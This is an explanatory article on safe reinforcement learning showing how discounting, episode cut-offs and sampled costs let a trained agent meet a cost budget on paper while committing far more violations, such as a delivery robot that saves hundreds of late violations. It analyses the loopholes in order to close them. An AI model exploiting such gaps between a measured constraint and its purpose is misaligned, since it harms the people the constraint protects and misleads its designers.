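# How discounting, episode cut-offs and sampling let violations escape cost constraints in reinforcement learning

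## How a cost constraint is written and added up over time

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also tries to limit the harm the agent does, most commonly by adding a second number, the cost, which the designer assigns to unsafe behaviour. The agent must then get as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost within a set budget. For example, a delivery robot might receive reward for each parcel it delivers and incur cost whenever it drives too close to a pedestrian.

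The budget applies to a total, so someone has to decide how to compute that total. Some common ways of computing it let a robot stay within budget while doing far more harm than its designer meant to tolerate, because of when the harm occurs.

### The model and its formula

The problem is usually modelled as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, the world is in some state $s_t$, which for the robot consists of its position, its speed and the locations of the people around it. The agent picks an action $a_t$, such as a motor command. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. The agent chooses its actions using a policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each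 action available in each state. Each step also yields a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$.

The cost of a violation can be fixed or can grow with its severity. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the default cost is 1 on any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) assigns a fixed cost for speeding or leaving the permitted region, and a cost that increases with height above a set limit. Safety Gym supplies only the per-step costs. The human designer sets the budget, and the algorithm determines how the costs are added up.

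The standard way to make that decision appears in Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\right] \le d$$

Here $d$ is the budget and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number below 1. A cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 counts as 1 now, about 0.90 ten steps from now and about 0.37 a hundred steps from now. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, and the learning problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward.

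The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that might happen under the policy, so the constraint limits the average cost but does not rule out any particular violation. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a process that must stay below a maximum temperature. The CMDP keeps the expected cost of overheating below a threshold over many episodes, but individual runs may still overheat.

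### A running example

Suppose a delivery robot trains in episodes of 1,000 steps, after which the simulator resets. Each step that the robot spends too close to a pedestrian is a violating step and incurs a cost of 1. The designer will tolerate an average of 25 violating steps per episode, or 2.5% of steps. The learning algorithm uses a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$.

These numbers are typical. Ray and colleagues used 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25 in all their constrained experiments. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses 25 as the native cost limit of Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The sample code in a recent textbook (Bista, 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning*) has a default discount factor of 0.99 for both reward and cost.

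If the robot violates the constraint on every step, the plain count reaches 1,000, but the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here. This bound is also called the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps ahead that still carry weight in a discounted total. The designer meant the limit of 25 as a number of violating steps, which is a fortieth of the worst-case count. The formula instead applies the limit to the discounted total, where 25 is a quarter of the worst case.

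### Three choices inside the sum

To see what else the formula settles, it helps to write the total more generally:

$$\text{total} = \sum_{t=0}^{H} w_t \, c(t\Delta)$$

In this version, $w_t$ is the weight on step $t$, $H$ is the last step counted, and $\Delta$ is the control step, the interval at which the agent observes, acts and usually incurs cost. The designer must choose all three, knowingly or not, and each choice makes the computed total differ from the harm done in a different way.

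Setting the weight $w_t$ to $\gamma^t$ discounts later costs, so a violation at step 500 of the robot's episode counts for less than a hundredth of one at step 0. Setting $w_t = 1$ gives the undiscounted cost, in which every step counts equally.

The constraint does not count costs incurred after the time limit $H$. If the robot is rolling towards a pedestrian at the end of step 999, the last step, no episode counts the collision. This happens because of truncation, which means stopping an episode at a time limit although the process would have continued. A single line of code can have this effect. Bista's sample implementation multiplies the predicted future cost by zero wherever a flag marks the end of an episode.

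The robot moves continuously, but its cost is sampled, so the sum includes only the costs at times $0, \Delta, 2\Delta$ and so on. The robot can enter and leave a pedestrian's space between two samples, and the recorded cost will be 0 at both.

Authors make these choices differently, often without comment. Ray and colleagues judged their agents by an undiscounted sum of costs over a finite episode. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the successor benchmark, defines the constraint with an infinite discounted sum, although its tasks are closely related to the earlier ones. Current papers still differ. *SGPC* (2026) sums over an infinite horizon with one discount factor for reward and cost, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives cost its own discount factor, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a finite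 horizon and no discount.

The stated reason for discounting costs in the same way as rewards is sometimes convenience. *FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) notes that the two discount factors could differ, then sets them equal "for notational simplicity". *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives a better reason. A discounted cost total has the same mathematical structure as a discounted reward total, so algorithms built for reward also work for cost with little change. With equal discount factors, the two even merge into a single quantity. The survey lists seven common ways to formulate a safety constraint and describes the discounted cost total as among the most popular.

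The question of how to add up costs over time is as old as the constrained Markov decision process. Routledge's contents list for Altman's book has separate entries for total cost and long-run average cost.

### Why anyone discounts

Discounting became standard for reward first, and the reasons are mostly about computation.

One reason to discount costs is that it keeps the total finite when a task never ends. Without discounting, a robot that runs forever has an infinite total cost whether it incurs a cost of 1 every tenth step or every second step, so the two cases can't be ranked by their totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are roughly 10 and 50.

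Another concerns how agents learn to predict cost. Let $V_C(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V_C(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_t + \gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\right]$$

An algorithm can start from any guess at $V_C$, compute the right-hand side, use the result as its new guess, and repeat. Suppose the current guess is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ in every state. The immediate cost is exact, and the update multiplies the error in the next state's prediction by $\gamma$, so the new guess is wrong by at most $\gamma\epsilon$. When $\gamma < 1$, this makes the update a contraction. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the largest error falls by at least 1% per round, and after about 460 rounds it is below 1% of its starting value. At $\gamma = 1$ this argument does not guarantee that the error shrinks.

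Discounting also reduces noise. An agent estimates future cost from sampled episodes, and each extra step adds randomness. If the costs at different steps were independent and equally variable, the plain sum over 1,000 steps would have 1,000 times the variance of a single step, while the sum discounted at 0.99 would have about 50 times. Real costs are not independent, since a robot that is too close to someone now is probably still too close a step later, but discounting still reduces the variance. Less noise makes it easier for the agent to work out what difference one action makes. When an action's effects show up within a few dozen steps, costs 800 steps later mostly add noise to that estimate. But when an action does have its effects 800 steps later, discounting shrinks them along with the noise.

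Theoretical guarantees also weaken as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far expected cost can exceed its limit after a single update of their algorithm, and that bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases this factor from ten thousand to a million, which makes the bound about a hundred times looser if its other terms stay fixed.

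None of these reasons depends on a pedestrian being hurt less when hit later. The discounted sum is the right count under one reading, in which the robot has a 1% chance of shutting down for good after every step. It would then reach step $t$ with probability $0.99^t$, and the discounted sum would equal the expected number of violations before shutdown. But the robot in the running example reliably completes its 1,000 steps, so this reading does not apply. The robot also does not need discounting to keep the sum finite, since its total can never exceed 1,000. Because the last step is fixed, an algorithm can compute values exactly by working backwards from the end, as long as it keeps track of the time left. The main remaining reasons to discount in this example are less noise and easier software.

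### Turning the budget into a price

Most algorithms for constrained problems enforce the budget indirectly, by training the agent on reward minus cost weighted by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the resulting problem as $\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\pi} \, J_R(\pi) - \lambda (J_C(\pi) - d)$, where $J_R$ is the expected discounted reward. Bista describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of constraint violation. When measured cost is above budget, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the excess, and when cost is below budget, it lets $\lambda$ fall, though never below zero. If a shortcut past a bus queue would gain the robot 3 units of reward and add 4 units of cost, it is worth taking when $\lambda$ is 0.5 but not when $\lambda$ is 1. The method works fairly well. Across the 18 constrained tasks of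 Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that agents trained this way ended with 2 to 3% of the excess cost that an unconstrained agent incurred, compared with 59% for the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues. But harm affects $\lambda$ only through $J_C$, so the agent is penalized too little for harm that the sum discounts and not at all for harm that it omits.

### What counts as a temporal loophole

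A temporal loophole is a way to satisfy a constraint as computed, while defeating its purpose, by changing when harm occurs. In the running example, the purpose is clear enough to check. A policy must average no more than 25 violating steps per episode, and it must not shift harm to times between checks or after the episode ends.

A policy can learn to commit violations late without representing the idea of evading a rule. Training shifts the policy towards whatever scores higher on reward minus weighted cost, so if violating late earns the same reward at a lower computed cost, the policy drifts towards late violations. Violations may also fall late without this drift. If the crowded part of the route comes last, an ordinary policy will commit most of its violations there, where discounting gives them little weight in the sum.

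This is a different fault from a wrong cost function. If the designer assigns a cost to the robot approaching adults but forgets children, the cost is wrong at the moment it occurs, and no way of adding up costs will correct it. People who doubt the value of constraints in AI safety usually have this kind of error in mind. Ray and colleagues describe the objection that a badly designed cost function produces an unsafe agent, so constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour somewhere else. They answer in part that agents can learn cost functions from human judgements. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) takes up that idea and infers both the cost function and the budget. It still defines cumulative cost as an infinite discounted sum, so the total can mislead even if the inferred cost function is perfect.

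One way to tell a wrong cost from a wrong total is to check the cost recorded at each step of an episode. If a reasonable person would dispute any of these entries, the cost is wrong. If every entry is right but the total is still misleading, the fault is in how the costs were added up.

The distinction between a problem with the cost function and a problem with the total is less clear in some cases. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the expected total treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, and they propose a measure based on how many costly steps occur in a row. For example, 25 separate one-step encounters with pedestrians have the same plain sum as a single 25-step pursuit of one pedestrian. This is a fault in the total only if the designer thinks the pursuit is worse than the same steps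 taken separately. Sampling is also a borderline case, because the recorded costs are all correct but some are missing. A designer could fix this by redefining each step's cost as the highest cost since the previous check, which would make it look like a cost-function problem. Sampling still belongs with discounting and truncation because in all three cases the rule for judging any given instant is sound, and the problem lies in how those judgements are combined into a total.

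## Why discounted costs make late violations cheap

With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight on a cost halves about every 69 steps, since solving $0.99^n = 0.5$ gives $n = \ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$. In the delivery robot's 1,000-step episode, a violation counts as 1 at step 0, about 0.5 at step 69, 0.1 at step 230 and 0.0066 at step 500. At step 999, the last one, it counts as 0.00004, so about 23,000 violations with that weight would equal one at step 0.

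The weights on all 1,000 steps add up to 100, and the first 69 steps make up half of that. Steps 500 to 999 together add up to only 0.65. The robot would therefore have a lower discounted cost if it crowded a pedestrian on every one of those 500 steps than if it did so only once, at step 0.

### Converting a limit on violations into a discounted budget

If the designer's limit of 25 were used directly as the discounted budget, the robot could violate the constraint on a random quarter of its steps, or 250 per episode on average. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that the limit in many tasks is an undiscounted sum over an episode, and it requires the limit and the cost total to be on the same scale.

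The usual fix is a conversion formula. Suppose the robot violates with the same probability $p$ on each of $T$ steps. Its expected undiscounted cost is $pT$, and its expected discounted cost is $p(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$. If the designer will tolerate $d$ violations, then $p$ can be at most $d/T$. Substituting that into the discounted cost gives the converted budget:

$$d_\gamma = \frac{d\,(1-\gamma^T)}{(1-\gamma)\,T}$$

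With $d = 25$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to 2.5.

The formula appears in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced CVPO, an off-policy algorithm that learns from stored past steps. CVPO estimates cost with a critic, a learned function that predicts discounted future cost from a state and an action, so its cost limit must be on the same discounted scale. The paper states the assumption that every step has "equal probability to violate the constraint". *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) derives the same formula by assuming that costs occur "uniformly". FSRL, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, also uses the formula to compute the threshold for its version of CVPO, with a default discount factor of 0.99. Its code comments there do not mention the assumption.

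### How 25 violations become 2 or 633

Nothing makes the robot spread its violations evenly. If it commits them all at the start, two cost $1 + 0.99 = 1.99$ and a third would bring the total to 2.97, so it can afford only two. If it instead behaves perfectly until step $n$ and then violates on every remaining step, its discounted cost is

$$\sum_{t=n}^{999} 0.99^t = \frac{0.99^n - 0.99^{1000}}{0.01}$$

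This falls within the budget of 2.5 once $n$ reaches 367. The robot can then violate on all 633 remaining steps, about 25 times as many as the designer meant to allow.

The gap depends heavily on the discount factor. In each row below, the designer wants at most 25 violations in 1,000 steps and uses the conversion formula.

| Discount factor | Half-life in steps | Converted budget | Most violations, all at the start | Most violations, all at the end |
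|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.5 | 0 | 928 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 2.5 | 2 | 633 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 15.8 | 15 | 42 |
| 1 | none | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Longer episodes make the problem worse. If the designer tolerates violations on 2.5% of steps in an episode of 10,000 steps, the converted budget is still 2.5. A robot that avoids violations for the first 368 steps can then violate on all the rest, which is now 96% of the episode. *Feasible Actor-Critic* drops the $\gamma^T$ term because it is negligible in long episodes, and converts a tolerated violation rate of 10% into a budget of 10. If that budget limited the discounted total from the start of a 1,000-step episode, it would permit 770 violating steps at the end, although a 10% rate allows only 100.

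These figures assume that the budget applies to the discounted total from the start of an episode, as in the standard formula. Not all algorithms that use the conversion apply the budget that way. The CVPO paper states the limit as a condition on the critic at every state, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* also applies the limit state by state. The robot with 633 late violations would fail the CVPO condition badly, because its predicted cost is almost 100 by step 367.

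FSRL compares the threshold with the critic's average prediction over a batch of stored states. Suppose that the states come evenly from whole episodes of the current policy, and that the critic is accurate and ignores anything after the time limit. A violation at step 0 then raises the prediction at only one step. A violation at step 900 also raises the predictions at hundreds of earlier steps, and these increases add up to nearly 100. Early violations therefore count less than late ones, and the robot could commit 79 violations at the start of the episode but only 25 at the end. In practice the stored states also come from older policies, so the real bias will differ, but the 2-versus-633 result clearly doesn't carry over to every algorithm that uses the formula.

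Some methods skip the conversion. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) adds the undiscounted costs so far to a discounted prediction of future cost, then compares the sum with a single limit, 25 in the paper's illustration. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run of 40 violations beginning at step 500 would add only 0.22 to the sum at step 0. The sum would first exceed 25 about 27 steps before the run began, which might be too late to avoid it. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) writes the constraint in discounted form "for consistency with common implementations", but its method learns from benchmark labels that depend on an undiscounted sum.

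Some experimental evidence suggests that the choice of scale matters. *SaFormer* (2023) tested methods that learn from a fixed dataset under both discounted and undiscounted limits. All the competing methods broke the undiscounted limits, while SaFormer still performed well. However, the discounted limit was 400 and the main undiscounted limit was 4,300, so one test may also have been stricter than the other. The result doesn't show that the competing methods were moving violations to the end of the episode.

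Discounting can also make a constraint stricter. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) replaces an undiscounted sum of costs over a short horizon with an infinite discounted sum. If a treatment policy incurs a cost of 0.1 on every step, the undiscounted sum over ten steps is 1, while the infinite sum discounted at 0.99 is 10. The paper argues that the discounted constraint is conservative when the horizon is short enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1. For the delivery robot, discounting loosens the constraint instead, because the episode is ten times as long as the effective horizon.

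### Whether the agent gains by waiting

The robot doesn't necessarily have a reason to save its violations for later. Its reward is usually discounted too. Suppose a shortcut brings reward $b$ and cost $k$, both at step $t$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ as the price of cost, the shortcut changes the training objective by

$$\gamma^t b - \lambda \gamma^t k = \gamma^t (b - \lambda k)$$

The discount factor shrinks the benefit and the penalty equally. If the shortcut is worth taking at step 500, it is also worth taking at step 0, where the discounted gain is larger.

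When the budget binds, timing makes little difference to how much reward the agent can earn from violations. If each violating step brings an extra reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a discounted budget of 2.5 limits the extra discounted reward to 2.5. Two early violations earn 1.99 and 633 late ones earn 2.5, a small difference that arises only because the robot can't commit half a violation at the start. Discounting reward and cost equally therefore removes the incentive to delay violations, but leaves the agent almost indifferent between 2 and 633 of them. Which it ends up with may depend on where the crowds are, or on chance during training.

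The agent has a real reason to wait if the benefit of a violation grows during the episode. If the streets fill up during the day, a shortcut might bring a reward of 1 at the start of an episode and 2 at the end, at the same cost. A late violation then earns more reward per unit of budget than an early one, so the best policy saves its violations for the final steps. Counting back from the end, the budget again runs out at step 367. An agent with an undiscounted budget might also save its violations for the end, but it could commit only 25.

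The designer can introduce a preference for late violations even if training doesn't. Suppose the designer trains many policies, discards those that exceed the discounted budget, and keeps the one with the highest undiscounted reward. The 633 late violations bring 633 units of extra reward, compared with 2 for the early ones, so the designer keeps the late violator. Checking the undiscounted cost as well would expose the problem. Discounting reward more slowly than cost creates a similar preference during training.

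The agent may also fail to learn about distant costs. Suppose the robot violates independently on 2.5% of its steps. Its discounted cost per episode then has a standard deviation of about 1.1. An action that causes one extra violation 10 steps later raises the total by 0.90, enough to detect after a few episodes. If the violation comes 500 steps later, the total rises by only 0.0066, and the agent would need to average about 28,000 episodes just to reduce the noise to that size. A good critic can reduce the noise, but if the action also brings an immediate reward, the agent will learn about the reward long before it learns about the harm.

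### The penalty needed to deter a delayed failure

The cancellation in the last equation also fails when an action's benefit comes now and its harm comes later, because discounting then shrinks only the harm. Suppose a shortcut earns 3 units of reward now and causes 4 units of cost 69 steps later, which the agent counts as 2. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the agent will take the shortcut.

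In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculate how large a penalty must be to prevent mistakes that make a later failure unavoidable, such as driving toward a pedestrian too fast to stop in time. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that failure follows such a mistake within $H$ steps. After a failure, the agent receives a reward of $-C$ on every step forever.

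To find a large enough $C$, they compare the best possible outcome of a mistake with the worst possible outcome of staying safe. At best, the agent earns the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the penalty begins. At worst, a safe agent earns the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ forever. Both discounted totals contain the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels in the comparison, so the penalty is large enough if

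$$(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max} - \gamma^H C < r_{\min}$$

Solving for $C$ gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 when failure comes within 10 steps, 1.7 within 100 steps and 151 within 500 steps. Since the agent incurs $C$ at every step forever after failure, the equivalent one-off penalty is $C/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 11 for a delay of 10 steps and 15,100 for 500. Thomas and colleagues used $H = 10$ in their experiments because they assumed that looking a short way ahead is enough to avoid most accidents. That assumption seems reasonable for a braking car, but less so for a robot that starts a job it can't finish before its battery runs out.

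In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a related result for a one-off penalty. If the time between the point of no return and the failure has an upper limit, then for any penalty above some finite threshold, the best policy avoids failure whenever possible and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Their sufficient penalty also grows exponentially with the time to failure, measured relative to the agent's horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the worst safe state earns nothing, their formula gives a penalty of about 13 for a delay of 10 steps and 15,300 for 500 steps, close to the figures from Thomas and colleagues.

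A penalty well above the threshold can make training harder, although in theory it does no harm. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. When Thomas and colleagues raised $C$, their agent committed fewer violations but took longer to learn to earn reward. *ROSARL* (2023) describes the same trade-off and proposes a way to estimate a suitable penalty during training. A penalty of 15,000 is likely to make training difficult in a task where no step earns more than 1.

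The Lagrange multiplier won't necessarily reach such a penalty either. It rises only while the measured cost is over budget, and one certain failure at step 500 adds just 0.0066 to a discounted total. As Massiani and colleagues point out, discounted risk is zero only if the agent never fails, so in principle a zero budget rules out late failures as well as early ones. The delivery robot's designer tolerates some violations, so its budget is above zero and doesn't rule them out.

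Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show why a penalty alone can't enforce a risk limit above zero. An agent can take a risky action that brings a reward but leads to failure one step later. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01, so an agent that makes the choice once is allowed to take the risky action with probability at most 0.1. With a penalty below 10 it always takes the action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, taking the action every time scores the same as taking it one time in ten. The example also shows how discounting weakens the limit, since a limit of 0.01 permits a real failure probability of 0.1 when the failure comes one step late.

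Randomness causes a further problem that no penalty can fix. Suppose one route carries a 1% chance of an immediate crash, and another leads to a certain crash after 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted probability of a crash is 0.01 on the first route and 0.0066 on the second. If the routes earn similar rewards, the agent prefers the certain crash, and a larger penalty strengthens that preference. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their result to random worlds, but it has the same problem. For a suitable penalty to exist, $q\gamma^H$ must exceed $p$, where $p$ is the highest failure probability they accept for a safe action and $q$ is the lowest probability that an unsafe action leads to failure within $H$ steps. Under their definitions $q$ can't exceed $p$, so no suitable penalty exists.

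An alternative is to penalise the agent before the failure happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) trains a classifier to predict whether the current state and action will lead to an unsafe state, then penalises the agent for the predicted risk at every step. The penalty starts as soon as the agent enters a dangerous region, so discounting shrinks it less. This depends on the classifier detecting the danger early. The paper derives a minimum penalty for this method too, assuming the predicted risk stays above some threshold while the agent is in the dangerous region.

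### Discounting as a random lifetime

The best defence of discounted cost is to interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the robot shuts down for good after each step. A late violation then counts for less because the robot is less likely to still be running by then.

The converted budget also makes sense under this reading. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot lasts 100 steps on average, so 2.5 violations per lifetime is a rate of 2.5%. A policy that behaves well until step 367 and then commits a violation at every step is no longer alarming, because only 2.5% of robots last that long. These last about another 100 steps on average, so the average over all robots is about 2.5 violations, although a few robots commit nearly all of them.

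This defence works only if shutdowns happen at the rate $\gamma$ implies and are equally likely at every step, whatever the agent does. If reckless driving wears out the robot, the survival probability depends on the policy, so a fixed discount factor is wrong. The harm must also stop at shutdown. If the operator replaces each broken robot with another that carries on from the same point, pedestrians still face the late violations.

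A discount factor chosen to make training easier is unlikely to meet the first condition. If the robot acts ten times a second, a discount factor of 0.99 implies an average lifetime of ten seconds. An average lifetime of a year requires a discount factor of about 0.999999997. The random-lifetime reading is a good reason to discount cost at a measured breakdown rate, but not to use the software's default of 0.99.

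Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that "to ensure safety, the calculation of probability cannot be discounted". They therefore discount the agent's reward but not its probability of reaching a failure state. They also want a policy that always takes the same action in a given state and is optimal from every state. They find that simple learning methods can oscillate between policies under these combined requirements, so they designed an algorithm to prevent this.

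## When reward and cost are discounted at different rates

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki in effect use two discount factors, and the benefit and the penalty of a violation then no longer shrink together. Let $\gamma_r$ be the discount factor for reward and $\gamma_c$ the one for cost. A violation at step $n$ that brings reward $b$ and cost $k$ changes the training objective by

$$\gamma_r^n b - \lambda \gamma_c^n k$$

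If $\gamma_c$ is smaller than $\gamma_r$, the penalty fades faster than the benefit, and any violation with a positive benefit eventually becomes worthwhile.

### A penalty that wears off

Suppose the delivery robot can gain an extra reward of 1 on any step by crowding a pedestrian, at a cost of 1. The discount factor is 0.99 for reward and 0.95 for cost, and the Lagrange multiplier is 10. At step 0, a violation brings 1 and incurs a penalty of 10. The ratio of benefit to penalty then grows by about 4.2% per step, so violating pays once

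$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^n > 10$$

At step 55, the discounted benefit of a violation is 0.575 and the discounted penalty is 0.595. At step 56, they are 0.570 and 0.566, so the best policy violates on every step from then on, forever if the task never ends. Its total discounted cost is only $0.95^{56}/0.05$, or about 1.13, even though a 1,000-step episode contains 944 violations.

Raising the multiplier only postpones the switch. Doubling it delays the switch by about 17 steps, and a multiplier of a million moves the first violation to step 335. The multiplier would have to reach about $8 \times 10^{17}$ to deter violations throughout a 1,000-step episode. With equal discount factors, any multiplier above 1 would be enough.

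A budget doesn't help much either. With a cost discount factor of 0.95, the converted budget is 0.5, which permits 928 late violations. The robot now has a strong reason to commit them, because they bring a discounted reward of about 48.5, compared with 2.5 for spreading 25 violations evenly over the episode.

### The switching step

Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz worked out the general theory in the 1990s. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) studies objectives that add up several discounted totals, each with its own discount factor. The robot's reward minus weighted cost is a sum of this kind. The paper proves that if there are finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal policy that becomes stationary after some step $N$, meaning that its actions from then on depend only on the current state.

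Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, reviews the proof and gives a formula for $N$. Number the discount factors from largest to smallest, $\beta_1 > \beta_2 > \dots > \beta_K$, so that total 1 has the slowest discounting. In the usual case, where each state has only one best action for total 1,

$$N = \min\left\{ n \ge 0 : \varepsilon_1 > \sum_{k=2}^{K} \left(\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_1}\right)^{n} \max_x \left[V_k(x) - V_k^-(x)\right] \right\}$$

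Here $V_k(x)$ is the highest value of total $k$ that any policy can reach from state $x$, and $V_k^-(x)$ is the lowest. Their difference is the most that the agent's behaviour can change that total. The ratio $(\beta_k/\beta_1)^n$ is the factor by which the weight of total $k$ has shrunk relative to that of total 1 after $n$ steps. Finally, $\varepsilon_1$ is the least the agent can lose on total 1 by taking one suboptimal action and then acting optimally.

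In the robot example, total 1 is the reward. Skipping one violation loses a reward of 1, so $\varepsilon_1 = 1$. Total 2 is the cost times $-10$, which ranges from 0 for a robot that never violates to $-10/0.05 = -200$ for one that always does. The formula therefore gives an upper bound of 129, the first $n$ at which $200 \times (0.95/0.99)^n$ falls below 1. The robot actually switches at step 56. The bound is higher because it is based on a single action changing the penalty total by up to 200, while skipping one violation changes it by only 10.

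Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, argue by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy takes an action after step $N$ that is suboptimal for total 1. The policy then loses at least $\varepsilon_1$ on that total, discounted from the current step. The most it could gain on all the other totals together is the sum in the formula, which is smaller than $\varepsilon_1$ after step $N$. Switching to the best policy for total 1 would therefore be an improvement, which contradicts the original policy's optimality. So after step $N$, every action of an optimal policy must be optimal for the slowest-discounted total alone.

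When reward is that total, the agent eventually ignores cost except to break ties. Under the theory, if two routes earn exactly the same reward, the agent uses the next total to choose between them, so the robot still takes the less crowded one. But the tie has to be exact. If the crowded route earns 0.001 more per step and costs 1 more, the robot in the example switches to it at step 224.

Near-ties also explain why the theorem needs a finite model. Carmon points out that with infinitely many states or actions, the smallest mistake $\varepsilon_1$ can be zero, and then no finite $N$ satisfies the formula. A real robot has a continuous range of positions and speeds, so the exact result doesn't apply to it. A weaker result does apply if the rewards and costs are bounded. For any positive tolerance, some policy that is stationary from some step on comes within that tolerance of the optimum.

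### What changes with a hard budget

The 1994 theorem and the formula for $N$ cover weighted sums with a fixed multiplier. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), also by Feinberg and Shwartz, covers problems with explicit constraints. If at least one policy meets the constraints, some optimal policy becomes stationary and stops randomising after a certain step. Before that step it may randomise, but this adds at most as many extra actions, counted over all states and times, as there are constraints.

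The robot with a budget of 0.5 has one constraint, so it needs to randomise only one decision. Violating on every step from 72 onwards uses 0.498 of the budget, and the rest allows a violation at step 71 with a probability of about 8%. The corresponding multiplier is about 18.7. At that value, the discounted reward gained by violating at step 71 equals the discounted cost times the multiplier.

The earlier conclusion also holds for constrained problems. If some policy stays strictly below the budget, an optimal constrained policy also maximises reward minus some finite multiplier times cost, so its late actions must favour the total that is discounted most slowly. A zero budget is an exception because the constraint itself forbids every violation, however late, even though no finite multiplier could enforce it here.

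*Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) covers the case closest to safe reinforcement learning, where the policy optimises one discounted total under one constraint that uses a different discount factor. It gives an algorithm for computing an optimal policy, whereas the 1995 paper gives a linear program for approximate solutions.

These policies must keep track of the time step. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) shows that, for a broad class of models with a single discount factor, a constrained problem always has an optimal policy that ignores the time step, provided the policy may randomise. With two discount factors, the best time-independent policy can score much lower than the best time-dependent one. In the example with a multiplier of 10, a robot that violates with the same probability $p$ on every step scores $100p - 200p$, so its best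 score is 0, which it gets by never violating. The robot that switches at step 56 scores about 45.6.

That shortfall is good for safety. If the robot may not use the time, and every step looks the same to it, the budget of 0.5 limits it to violating on 2.5% of steps, as the designer intended. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs with Multiple Rewards* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2005) restricts the search to policies that depend only on the state and never randomise, though it does so to make the problem computable. In practice this restriction is a weak safeguard, because the state often reveals the time. A robot that observes its battery level or the number of parcels left can learn to comply early and violate the constraint later, even without a clock.

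### Discounting cost more slowly

Swapping the two discount factors reverses the pattern. With 0.95 for reward and 0.99 for cost, the benefit shrinks faster over time than the penalty. At a multiplier of 0.1, the robot violates the constraint on steps 0 to 55 and not after that. At a multiplier of 1 or more, it never violates the constraint.

The converted budget of 2.5 is then too strict, because the robot gets the most reward by using it up immediately. It violates on steps 0 and 1, on step 2 with a probability of about 52%, and never after that. It commits about 2.5 violations on average, a tenth of what the designer would have accepted.

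Leaving cost undiscounted makes the limit apply to the actual number of violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* does this, combining discounted reward with a plain sum of costs. With a limit of 25, the robot would still commit all its violations in a single burst, over the first 25 steps.

### Mixing a discounted total with a long-run average

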